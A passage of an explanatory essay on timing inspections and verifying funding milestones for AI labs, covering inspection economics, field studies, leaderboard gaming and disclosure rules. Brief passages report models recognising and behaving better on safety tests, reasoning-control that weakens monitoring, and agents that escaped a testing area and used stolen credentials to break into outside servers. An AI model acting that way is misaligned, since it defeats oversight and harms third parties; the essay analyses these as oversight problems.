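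A month of work is worth $500,000 to the lab (10% of $5 million), the same as a month of diverting the money. But a lab that works finishes its project in 8.3 months on average, while a lab that diverts the money can continue for 50 months. Without inspections, a lab would expect $4.2 million from working and $25 million from diverting.

The inspections therefore have to reduce the diverting lab's average stay to 8.3 months. An announced inspection every 9.1 months does this. By the first date, 33% of honest labs are still running, so the investor usually pays for no inspections. Over the whole project, it expects to pay for 0.50 inspections.

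A surprise inspection with a 10% chance of arriving each month would deter the lab equally well. But an honest lab would face that 10% chance throughout its 8.3 months, so the investor would expect to pay for 0.83 inspections, about two-thirds more.

The extra cost comes from the early visits. In month 2, 79% of honest labs are still at work, and the investor would have to pay to inspect all of them. If the investor waits until month 9.1, it pays less than half as often. The threat to a diverting lab is nearly as strong, because its project has an 83% chance of still running when the auditors arrive.

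The same point can be put as a curve. Let X be the chance that an honest lab is still running on the inspection date, which is also the investor's expected cost for that visit. The threat to a diverting lab is proportional to X raised to the power

(λ_B + r)/(λ_G + r),

where λ_G is the rate at which work brings breakthroughs, λ_B is the rate at which neglect brings breakdowns, and r is the rate at which the project ends for other reasons. Here the power is 0.02/0.12, or one-sixth. A power below one gives a curve that bends downwards, so a lottery over dates deters less than a single date with the same expected cost.

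### Surprise visits for preventing something

Now suppose the investor pays a team $100,000 a month to protect a trained AI model from theft. Doing the job properly costs $90,000, which leaves the team $10,000. A team that neglects the job keeps the whole $100,000, but has a 10% chance each month of a breach that ends the contract. As before, the contract also has a 2% chance each month of ending for other reasons.

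A diligent team lasts 50 months on average and makes $500,000. Without inspections, a negligent one lasts 8.3 months and makes $833,000.

With announced dates, the investor has to inspect every 7.6 months and expects to pay for 6.1 inspections over the contract. With surprise visits, an 8% chance of inspection each month is enough. A negligent team then faces a combined risk of about 20% a month from breaches, inspections and everything else, so it lasts five months on average and makes $500,000, the same as a diligent team. The investor expects to pay for only 4.0 inspections, about a third fewer than with announced dates.

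A team that neglects security has little reason to fear a distant inspection, because it will probably have had a breach by then. It has a 40% chance of still holding the contract in month 7.6, compared with 86% for a diligent team. The exponent in the formula is now six, so the curve bends upwards and a spread of dates deters more than a single date at the same cost.

That curve alone would favour an extreme lottery, with an inspection either tomorrow or years from now. But once tomorrow had passed, the team would know it was safe for years and could stop working. With a constant monthly risk of inspection, the team never knows it is safe, which is also why Green and Taylor use a constant risk during probation.

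If neglect has no effect on how long the project lasts, announced and surprise inspections cost the same, so secrecy has no value of its own in this model. But the case for surprise is stronger when the developer is more impatient than the investor. A lab that desperately needs cash this quarter worries less about an inspection next year, as does a team that expects a breach before then.

### When an inspector can miss things

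Real auditors sometimes miss neglect. Suppose neglect leaves evidence only after two months on average. A team that had just started neglecting the work would probably pass a second inspection held soon after the first, so that inspection would be mostly wasted. This gives the investor a reason to space out its visits.

For the security team, the best policy starts with a period after each inspection when the investor doesn't visit. On the day that period ends, the investor inspects with some probability. If it doesn't inspect then, it has the same chance of inspecting each month until it does, and then the cycle starts again.

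| Inspection policy for the security team | Expected inspections over the contract |
|---|---|
| Announced, every 7.5 months | 6.2 |
| Surprise at any time, about 12% a month | 5.9 |
| Quiet for 3.6 months, a 32% chance on the last day, then about 12% a month | 5.2 |

When the developer is working to finish a project, the need to space out inspections strengthens the case for regular announced dates. Announced dates also remain best when neglect shortens the project only slightly.

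Both results assume that evidence of neglect lasts. If a week or two of hard work can erase that evidence, the developer can neglect the work for months and then work hard just before a known inspection date. When the evidence can be erased quickly enough, random inspections are best.

### Inspecting to learn

An investor may also inspect to learn how the project is going. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, study a regulator and a firm whose quality switches between high and low. The firm's effort makes high quality more likely. Each inspection makes the current quality public, and the firm earns more when the public believes its quality is high.

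The regulator should inspect at random, with an inspection equally likely at any time, if it cares mostly about the firm's effort, and on a fixed schedule if it cares mostly about knowing the quality. Just after an inspection, the regulator knows the quality and would learn little from another. A scheduled review can wait until that knowledge is out of date enough to justify the cost of a visit, while a random one may come too soon.

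Varas and colleagues find that when both aims matter, the regulator should give each firm a "holiday" from inspections after inspecting it. When the holiday ends, the regulator inspects some of the firms and moves the rest to a pool from which it picks firms to inspect at random. The security team's quiet period follows the same pattern, but the regulator waits because it would learn little so soon after an inspection, whereas the investor waits because neglect takes time to leave evidence.

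The model offers an explanation for some familiar practices. US aviation rules require certain aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours, because finding a fault is so valuable. Restaurant inspectors tend to arrive unannounced, because a restaurant could otherwise clean up for the day.

An investor deciding whether to release a tranche is mostly in the aircraft inspector's position. It needs current information on the day it decides, and a random visit four months earlier would be a poor substitute.

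### Inspectors who may not turn up

Suppose the investor promised the security team an 8% chance of a visit each month, and a year has passed without one. Even if the investor kept its promise, there was a 37% chance of this happening, so the team can't tell whether it was lucky or the investor skipped visits to save money. If the dates had been announced, the team would have noticed the first missed visit.

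*Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an inspector who can't commit to a policy and needs a reason to inspect. The firm knows whether it is complying with the rules and can report a breach itself.

In the best arrangement, the inspector visits at fixed intervals as long as the firm reports that it is complying. When the firm admits a breach, the inspections stop, because a firm has no reason to invent one, and it pays a continuing fine until it reports that it has fixed the problem. The firm also pays less if it reports a breach early. Otherwise it would be tempted to keep quiet and hope to fix the problem before the next known inspection date.

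Random timing saves an inspector money if it can commit to its plan in advance, but gains it nothing otherwise. An inspector that can't commit would pick at random only among dates that suit it equally well, so it could do just as well by always choosing the earliest of them.

Wagner and Knoepfle suggest ways to get some of that commitment. An organisation can have one group plan the inspections and another carry them out, or it can inspect a random sample and publish records that anyone can verify. An investor in a single lab could have an accounting firm draw the dates and record them, so that the investor can't quietly skip a visit.

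Wagner and Knoepfle also give an example of what can happen when self-reporting replaces inspection. The US Federal Aviation Administration increasingly let aircraft manufacturers certify their own work, and by 2018 Boeing was certifying nearly all of its work itself. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people, and a congressional investigation largely blamed "grossly insufficient oversight". In Wagner and Knoepfle's model, firms report honestly only because they expect an inspector to find any breach they hide.

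A similar clause for an AI lab could suspend security inspections once the lab reports a lapse and reduce its funding until it fixes the problem. The reduction would have to be smaller for a lapse the lab reports promptly than for one an inspector discovers.

### Where to put a single review

An inspection can also motivate a developer with the prospect of a reward. Cetemen and colleagues study an employer that can review a project once before it ends and can't pay more than a fixed maximum bonus. If that maximum is low, the employer can use the rest of the project as an extra reward for good early work.

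At the review, the employer dismisses a worker with poor results. A worker with middling results gets a demanding target for the remaining period, and a worker with good results gets an easier one. If the results are outstanding, the employer may pay the full bonus immediately and ask for no more work.

A very early review does more harm than good in this model, because the results are mostly noise and the employer would be handing out rewards and dismissals almost at random. Clear-cut evidence, such as a working prototype, could make an early review less harmful. Waiting makes the results more informative but leaves less of the project to offer as a reward, until at the very end the employer can offer only money.

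In one numerical example, the best time for an announced review of an 18-month project is a little over ten months in. The 5.5% gain from randomising comes from a secret lottery with a 72% chance of a review after about five weeks and a 28% chance of one shortly before month 10. The later review provides most of the motivation, while the earlier one leaves nearly the whole project for the investor to use as a reward. The worker chooses how hard to work without knowing which date was drawn.

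This gain depends on the worker being unable to change course. If five weeks pass without a review, the worker knows that it will come near month 10 and may want to ease off. Cetemen and colleagues also test a lottery that keeps the worker working even when the worker is free to ease off. It still beats every announced date that also keeps the worker working, but the gain they establish is only about 0.6%. An investor would hardly notice that gain, and running a secret lottery might well cost more than it adds.

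When the employer can pay a large enough bonus, it does better to skip the review and base pay on the final result. The owners of a frontier AI lab may gain billions from a successful product, so an investor has less need for a midterm review to motivate them. The investor may still need a review to decide whether to stop funding the lab.

### Nursing homes that relax after an inspection

US states must inspect each nursing home without notice at least every 15 months, and about once a year on average. The homes can still guess roughly when an inspection will happen, since 74% of inspections come between 40 and 60 weeks after the last one.

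*Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) measures nursing homes' effort between inspections. Its index of effort combines daily payroll records from 2017 to 2019 with data on care, such as how often homes use antipsychotic drugs. Effort stays high for a while after an inspection, when inspectors may return to check that the home has fixed its problems. It then falls, and rises again as the next inspection becomes likely. Homes in states with shorter inspection cycles raise their effort sooner, which suggests that they are responding to the cycle.

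Patient survival follows the same pattern. When a home's effort is one standard deviation higher, patient mortality is 5.4% lower. Patients' predicted health barely changes over the cycle, so the homes are probably not just admitting healthier people before an inspection.

Gandhi and colleagues then use a model fitted to these data to simulate other schedules with the same number of inspections.

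| Inspection schedule | Lives saved a year, compared with no inspections | Regulator's information about quality |
|---|---|---|
| Same week in every cycle | 771 | 56.3% |
| Current schedule | 886 | 56.3% |
| Equal chance every week | 978 | 54.8% |

(In the last column, 0% means no inspections and 100% means the regulator always knows the current quality.) Making the inspections unpredictable would save 92 more lives a year, about as many as doing 10% more inspections. The regulator would lose little information, so the conflict that Varas and colleagues describe is mild here. But this is a simulation, and the prediction depends on homes responding to a steady risk of inspection in the way the model assumes.

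The gain comes from two features of the industry. First, a small risk of inspection raises effort a good deal, but each further increase adds less, so a steady moderate risk produces more effort than a high risk concentrated in a few weeks. Second, recent effort affects the inspection result much more than older effort. In the fitted model, about three-quarters of the effort that affects the result comes from the same week, so a home can cram for an inspection, which favours surprise.

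An inspection can be useful even if nursing homes prepare for it. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, find that nearly all the improvements homes make for an inspection disappear as soon as it ends. Even so, patients admitted to higher-rated homes are less likely to die. If every home prepares, the results exaggerate how good each one is but can still show which are better. That helps someone choosing between several homes more than an investor deciding whether one lab is good enough.

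### Fish vendors who learn the schedule

A trial in Chile directly varied how predictable inspections were. The government bans the sale of Pacific hake, an overfished species, every September. For the 2015 ban, Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak (2018), in *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation*, worked with the national fisheries agency to randomly assign inspections among 106 groups of market vendors. Inspectors visited 39 groups on a predictable schedule and 44 on an unpredictable one, and the other 23 got no extra inspections. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and paid a $200 fine.

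The researchers sent shoppers to try to buy hake, because vendors who hid it from inspectors would still sell it to customers. Predictable inspections reduced the share of stalls selling any hake by 6 percentage points compared with the uninspected groups, a fall too small to distinguish from chance. Unpredictable inspections reduced it by 19 points. Both estimates have standard errors of eight or nine points, so the true gap between the two effects could be much smaller or larger than 13 points.

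Some vendors hid hake in coolers. Others put fresh hake on ice and said they had caught it in August, before the ban, and inspectors seldom fined them for it. Where inspections followed a predictable schedule, this trick became more common as the month went on.

More frequent inspections also worked less well. Weekly visits reduced hake sales by 16 points, while visiting the same vendors several times a week reduced them by only 7 points, again too small a drop to distinguish from chance. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak think the extra visits taught vendors what the inspectors would overlook. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022), a later version of their study, finds that the vendors' tricks spread over time as a model of learning would predict.

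A lab that goes through the same audit every quarter may learn which logs the auditors read. The inspection models leave out this learning because their inspectors are equally effective at every visit. If labs do learn this way, changing what the auditors examine might help as much as changing the date.

Unpredictable schedules cost the Chilean agency about 10% more because inspectors had to be on call for longer. This extra cost reduces the advantage of surprise, and would outweigh it if the advantage were small.

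### A few hours' warning in Los Angeles

Los Angeles County inspects restaurants and food shops without notice, but many of them share a building. When an inspector visits several on the same day, the later ones can expect to be inspected. *Inspection Regimes and Regulatory Compliance* (Makofske, 2018) uses 9,545 inspections of 1,913 businesses to compare each business's results on those days with its results on days when it was the only one inspected.

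Inspectors found 7.75% more violations on days with no warning, and 16.3% more of the most serious kind, or about one extra serious violation for every 36 inspections. The true effect of a warning is probably larger, because the first business inspected on a shared day also gets no warning.

A business could have had only a few hours to prepare, so even short notice changes what an inspector sees. Some problems, such as a dirty counter, take minutes to fix, but others take longer, which may be why most violations were still there.

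### What carries over to an AI lab

Nursing homes, fish vendors and restaurants have to maintain a standard rather than finish a project. The field evidence therefore supports surprise visits for upkeep. It doesn't test whether announced dates are cheaper for innovation, a claim that still rests on theory.

Security at an AI lab resembles this kind of upkeep. Staff have to install updates, limit who can copy the model and investigate alerts, and a lab under pressure can put all of this off without anyone outside noticing. It can then do much of the work the day before a visit. Reliable logs would make the delay harder to hide, because an inspector could see what the lab did in the months before.

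Research is hard to do at the last minute, even when a lab knows the review date. A lab that has diverted its funding for nine months can't produce a prototype in a week. But it might be able to tune a model in that time for a test whose contents it knows, so passing such a test wouldn't show that the lab had spent the funding on the agreed work.

The sanctions also differ, since a $200 fine is easy to impose, while stopping a large lab's funding hurts both the lab and the investor. In theory, a larger penalty lets the investor inspect less often, but only if the lab believes the investor would impose it. Regulators also inspect thousands of similar businesses, so the number of random inspections averages out across them. An investor with one lab might inspect three times in a year on a random schedule, or not at all.

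Los Angeles restaurants can expect an inspector at any time, but an investor has only the access its contract provides. If a lab can delay a visit by a week, the inspection is effectively announced in advance.

### Two kinds of date in one contract

An investor can choose between an announced and a private inspection date by asking whether neglect would make the project last longer or end sooner. A lab that neglects its research takes longer to reach a capability milestone and keeps receiving funding in the meantime, which favours an announced date. A lab that neglects security or safety work is more likely to have an accident that ends the project, which favours a private date.

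The same lab does both, so one contract may need both kinds of date. It could set a milestone review for month 12 and also allow security inspections at random times, each followed by a period with no inspections.

Checking security during the milestone review would be cheaper, since the auditors would already be in the building. But this would repeat the Los Angeles problem, because the lab would know when to tidy up. The lab may also be tempted to move people from security to research in the weeks before the milestone date. The contract should therefore still allow security inspections during those weeks, even if they would be inconvenient for everyone.

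## Checking a milestone that the developer measures itself

A review date sets when a lab must show its results. The lab still chooses the test, which version of the model takes it, how much effort goes into each run and which runs to report. These choices also affect whether to keep the date secret, because a secret date is useful to Green and Taylor's investor only when the investor can't check the milestone.

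### Dressing up an interim result

Cornelli and Yosha (2003), in *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities*, study a venture capitalist who funds a start-up's project in stages. Like an AI developer that measures its own milestones, the entrepreneur has a reason to make short-term results look better than they are, because good results make the venture capitalist less likely to stop funding the project. An earlier version, *Stage financing and the role of convertible debt* (1997), concludes that an entrepreneur always does this when the investor holds an ordinary mixture of debt and shares.

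Convertible securities weaken the temptation. A good result still keeps the project funded, but it also makes the investor more likely to swap its debt for shares, which leaves the entrepreneur with less of the profit.

Suppose a founder gets nothing if the investor stops, $20 million on average if the investor remains a lender, and $10 million if it converts. With honest results, the chances of these outcomes are 30%, 50% and 20%, so the founder expects $12 million. Dressing up the results changes the chances to 10%, 20% and 70%, which lowers the founder's expected profit to $11 million. If the investor instead has no right to convert, and the founder gets $17 million whenever the project continues, dressing up the results raises the founder's expected profit from $11.9 million to $15.3 million.

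The deterrent is weaker for a founder who knows that the company is poor. An investor that converts because of a false result gives up debt worth more than the shares it receives, and the founder gains the difference.

Anthropic issues convertible notes to Amazon, but Amazon's own deliveries trigger the funding, so a better test score would not bring the money sooner. A lab that sells new shares at the market price has more reason to make its results look better, since a high score can both release the tranche and raise the share price.

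*Manipulation and Fraud with Staged Financing* (2015) finds that total manipulation can be higher or lower with two rounds of short-term funding than with long-term funding. Measures against fraud have more effect when they target the first round. An investor with a limited budget for checking should therefore probably spend more of it on the first milestone than on later ones.

### Reporting the best run

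A lab can overstate its progress without falsifying anything, because test scores depend partly on luck. Suppose a tranche depends on a model solving at least 70 out of 100 tasks, with new tasks in each run. The investor wants to fund a model that solves 75% of such tasks in the long run, but not one that solves 65%. In a single run, the stronger model passes 90% of the time and the weaker one 17%.

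If the lab runs the test n times and reports only the best score, its chance of passing is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the chance of passing in one run. The last column below assumes that the investor initially thought the two models equally likely.

| Number of runs | Weaker model passes | Stronger model passes | Chance that a model that passes is the stronger one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 90% | 84% |
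| 3 | 43% | 99.9% | 70% |
| 5 | 61% | Almost 100% | 62% |
| 10 | 85% | Almost 100% | 54% |

A pass after ten hidden runs gives the investor almost no new information. Seeing all ten scores would be very useful, because the weaker model's average would reach 70 less than 0.1% of the time and the stronger model's would almost never fall below it.

Rerunning the same 100 tasks would produce less variation than the table assumes, because the only variation would come from randomness in the model's answers. A lab can add variation by entering several versions of the model. If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain from choosing the best one is real, but the investor can't tell how much.

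A lab that can choose when to report gets extra chances to pass, even if it hides nothing about the run it reports. Suppose the lab with the weaker model takes the test once a month. It has a 90% chance of passing at least once within a year, and can then truthfully report that it passed. If the date is announced and only one official run counts, the chance falls to 17%. This restriction works only if the lab can't take the test in private beforehand and submit an earlier score.

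### Private versions on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023, ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The site combines these votes into model ratings, which AI companies advertise and the press follows.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that the site had let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best. Meta tested 27 in the months before it released its Llama 4 models. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the study's figures for January to March 2025 were 10 for Google and 7 for Amazon.

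Some of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that the site showed a Cohere model to visitors less often than competing models. Their interest in the outcome is a reason for care, but the operators of the leaderboard, now called Arena, did not deny the private testing. They replied that a future policy would state explicitly that every provider may test several versions.

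Frequent testing also gave companies data they could train on. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the leaderboard's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received 29.7%. When the researchers experimentally raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a test built from similar requests rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. A model can improve this much on one kind of test without improving as much at other work.

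Meta's leaderboard entry also differed from the model it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version did significantly worse when it joined the leaderboard, according to The Decoder.

The rules have since become stricter in some ways. If a company releases a model it had tested anonymously, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. Under a policy Arena updated in April 2026, a company that wants a score published before release must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score. It must also give the site access to the model for at least 30 days.

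Fresh votes remove the luck from a score chosen as the best of many. But Singh and colleagues also wanted the site to publish every private score and limit how many versions a company could test, perhaps to three at a time. The current rules still let a company test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw any version. A reader of the leaderboard therefore can't tell whether a model was the company's only attempt or the best of 27.

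### Choosing the test and the effort behind it

Two reasonable measures can rank the same models in opposite orders. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and lower is better. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 does better than its o3 model on this measure, with a loss of about 0.876 compared with about 0.90. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests, and on Anthropic's internal version of it, o3 leads by 149 to 137.

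*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's discussion of the two measures. Much of o3's ability came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that hardly changes the loss. An investor that agreed to release a tranche at a loss of 0.88 would have paid for GPT-4.5 but not for the more capable o3.

The score also depends on who grades the answers. SWE-bench Verified is a test in which AI agents fix bugs in real software and automated checks decide whether each fix works. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the people who maintain the software would reject roughly half of the fixes that pass. A lab that scores 60% on the automated checks might therefore score only about 30% if the maintainers graded the fixes.

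Preparing the model before a test can matter even more. Some AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text for signs of misbehaviour. A model that can easily control what it writes there might be harder to monitor, so a low score for such control is reassuring. METR gave four models a small amount of training in following instructions about their reasoning, and their average score on different tasks rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. A tester who skipped this training would have reported a score about a third as high.

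A lab wants a high score when a tranche of funding depends on it, but may prefer a low one when a high score would require expensive safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its safety evaluations had lacked basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as having it reason step by step or make several attempts. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. An investor that receives a lab's results for both funding milestones and safety evaluations can at least compare how hard the lab tried to get a high score in each.

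Some models can also recognise when they are taking a safety test. In *Measuring alignment eval tells* (2026), Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI agents to examine 19 tests of whether a model behaves well and 36 tests of what it can do. Recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a lab can report the score honestly and still be wrong about how the model behaves in use.

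### Choosing when to publish

OpenAI released a valuable record of its progress in November 2026, on a date it chose. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, its model from 2022. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of the company but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

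Two days later METR published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published results, leaving out one internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At those rates, it would fall by 0.117 in the nine months from February to November, compared with 0.066 in the three years before. Outsiders could see the change in the published results only after it had been under way for most of a year.

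They also disagree about what it means. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests that OpenAI may not have adjusted for a change in how its models divide text into pieces, which would alter the scores. The test set was also small, though Mowshowitz doubts that measurement problems explain the whole pattern. A forum user, gw (2026), argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the steep line partly reflects a backlog and may not continue.

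Outsiders can't easily settle the matter by repeating OpenAI's measurement, because the test data come from the company's own code. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss record in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Each lab uses its own data and units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels.

OpenAI had not promised to publish these losses on any date, so outsiders could not infer from its silence in the spring and summer that progress had sped up. If it had promised quarterly figures, people would at least have asked questions when it missed a quarter.

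Delay can do more harm when the news is bad. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". An investor that paid a lab every month and learned of the breach only when the government did could have released two or three tranches in the meantime.

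### Rules that set a reporting date

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary plan for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force since July 2026 requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers the models as they stood at most 30 days before publication, so a reader may be relying on information seven months old just before the next report appears.

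Anthropic partly fills this gap with a faster deadline. It must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model used internally could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. The deadline applies to risks from AI systems that act against their developers' intentions or that automate AI research.

The three-month window for Risk Reports still lets a company choose when to publish. It could publish after three months if the news is good or wait for six if the news is bad. An investor that wants comparable reports should ask for them on specific dates.

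A developer can also change a deadline it set voluntarily. Anthropic's earlier policy required evaluations every three months, and in 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round three days late. It said the extra time had improved the evaluations, and it lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. That is a fair reason, but an investor would want to approve such a change, since a lab that often ran late could otherwise keep extending its deadline.

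The policy also includes a roadmap of safety goals. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out, Anthropic says that missing these goals would reflect poorly on the company but that they are not hard commitments. An investor should treat them like the target date in Senkov's quantum computing example, which does not affect the funding.

US state laws set deadlines that a developer can't change on its own. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

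| Rule | What the developer must disclose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months |
| Anthropic's policy | Analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | 30 days after Anthropic identifies it |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it |
| SB 53 | Report on a new frontier model | By the day of release |
| SB 53 | Material change to the safety framework | 30 days after the change |
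| RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer learns of it |

The incident deadlines depend on what the developer notices and how it classifies the event. California's definition of a critical incident mostly concerns deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm and models that deceive their own developer in dangerous ways, so it probably would not cover a breach like the one in Australia if its direct effects were minor. California's developers also report incidents to a state office, which does not have to share the details with investors.

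SB 53's duties apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a total that the developer calculates itself. According to Faisal, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 were trained with fewer. If Anthropic counts operations the way the law does, those models fall outside the legal definition of a frontier model, however capable they are.

The penalties are also small compared with AI funding deals. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, while Google's conditional commitment to Anthropic is $30 billion. An investor could define incidents more broadly in its own contract, require the developer to report them within 72 hours, and hold back the next tranche until the developer has reported them.

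### What outside evaluators can see

METR can test a public model without much help from its developer. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) rely on such tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. But a lab may reach a milestone months before it releases the model. For example, the lowest point on Anthropic's published loss curve represents a system the company uses only internally.

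An outside evaluator usually needs a developer's permission to examine the developer's systems or investigate an incident. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that some of its agents had escaped from a testing area and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The agents had used stolen credentials to look for information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

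In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It gave no more detail, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this account. Balesni said OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Korbak said he was told the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three wrote that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They feared the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about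 safety, and urged it to keep its promise to allow outside safety monitors inside the company.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A lab has good reasons to protect trade secrets, and an evaluator needs employees who can explain what the documents leave out. If employees are unsure what they may share, the evaluator will learn less from them. A funding contract can reduce this uncertainty by listing the records the evaluator will receive and the employees who may answer its questions.

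Under its policy, Anthropic gives outside reviewers a version of its Risk Reports that is redacted only for legal reasons, and asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company, and they may criticise it publicly as long as they protect confidential information.

However, Anthropic has to arrange a review only in limited circumstances, such as when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits important information. Anthropic's leaders decide whether a model can automate AI research, and they or the company's oversight bodies decide whether the omissions are important. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review.

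Reviewers get the report and some answers to follow-up questions, but the policy gives them no right to rerun the evaluations. They can spot weak reasoning more easily than a failed run the report omits. Faisal writes that Kaplan has proposed placing outside auditors inside labs to verify measurements on unreleased models. That would suit a funding milestone better, because the auditor could see failed runs and check which version of the model was tested. The expert panel that must verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI would need similar access.

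### A checklist for a verifiable milestone

When a tranche depends on a test score, the investor and the lab can agree on four things before the first payment.

1. Name the test in advance. The contract should give the pass mark, the grader, the number of attempts at each task, and the tools and computing time that the model may use. The lab can see sample tasks, but the final ones should stay hidden until the review date.

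2. Fix the version. Before the test, the lab gives an outside party a digital fingerprint of the model, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It also records the model's instructions and any software that helps it work. If the investor is paying for a product, the tested version should be the one that customers will get.

3. Disclose all runs. From the day the contract is signed, the lab logs every attempt at the test or a close copy of it, including failures and versions it later dropped. An auditor compares the log with the lab's computing records. The lab reports the average score for each version as well as the best.

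4. Have an outsider repeat the test, and pay on the outsider's score. With 400 new tasks and a pass mark of 70%, the weaker model in the earlier example would pass about 2% of the time and the stronger one 99%. The evaluator's fee should be the same whether the model passes or fails. A lower score on the repeat is not proof of cheating, since the weaker model's best result in ten runs averages about 72, and an honest repeat would bring it back to around 65.

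## Keeping to the date when a milestone is missed

Suppose an outside evaluator runs the agreed test on the review date and the lab fails it. Under the contract, funding stops. But the investor can change the contract with the lab's consent, which a lab that wants more money will give. The case for an announced date depends on the investor keeping to the original contract and on the lab reporting when it promised to.

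### A promise to stop that the investor would rather break

An investor offers a lab two tranches of $12 million, one for each year, and will pay the second only if the lab reaches a milestone by month 12. In the first year the lab can either work on the project, which gives it a 70% chance of reaching the milestone, or divert the money to research it likes better, which is worth $3 million to the lab but gives it no chance of reaching the milestone. The second tranche is worth $5 million to the lab.

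To keep the game short, assume that the lab always works in the second year. It then has a 70% chance of finishing a product worth $50 million to the investor if it has reached the milestone, and a 30% chance if it hasn't.

If month 12 arrives without the milestone, the first $12 million is already spent, so the investor is right to ignore it when deciding whether to continue. Another $12 million buys a 30% chance of $50 million, which is worth $15 million, so the investor expects to gain $3 million by continuing.

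The lab can work this out in month 1. The table gives each side's expected gain over both years.

| | Lab works in year one | Lab diverts the money in year one |
|---|---|---|
| Investor stops after a miss | Lab $3.5m, investor $4.1m | Lab $3.0m, investor −$12.0m |
| Investor always extends | Lab $5.0m, investor $5.0m | Lab $8.0m, investor −$9.0m |

The lab will work on the project if it believes the investor will stop funding at the review date, but it will divert the money if it expects an extension. An investor that foresees this won't pay the first tranche. A project worth $4.1 million to the investor then gets no funding because the lab can't trust the investor to end it.

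The lab will divert the money if it thinks it has more than a 14% chance of getting an extension after a miss. A rival funder has the same effect as a lenient investor. However firm the first investor is, the date won't motivate a lab that has more than a 14% chance of replacing the lost tranche elsewhere.

### When stopping is in the investor's own interest

Senkov's investor doesn't promise to stop funding and doesn't need to, because the review date is late enough that a lab without a prototype by then is no longer worth funding.

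For the $21 million product with a final deadline in month 30, Senkov's formulas give the lab an announced date of about month 13.5. At that point, another month costs $1 million and has roughly a 10% chance of producing a prototype, which would be worth $8.9 million to the investor. The month is therefore worth about $890,000 on average, so the investor stops because going on would lose it about $110,000.

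That small margin gives the investor little reason to carry out its threat. If it could choose its own date, month 6, it would have even less reason to keep to it exactly. Waiting one more month would cost it only about $5,000, because an investor's preferred date is the point at which continuing and stopping are equally good for it.

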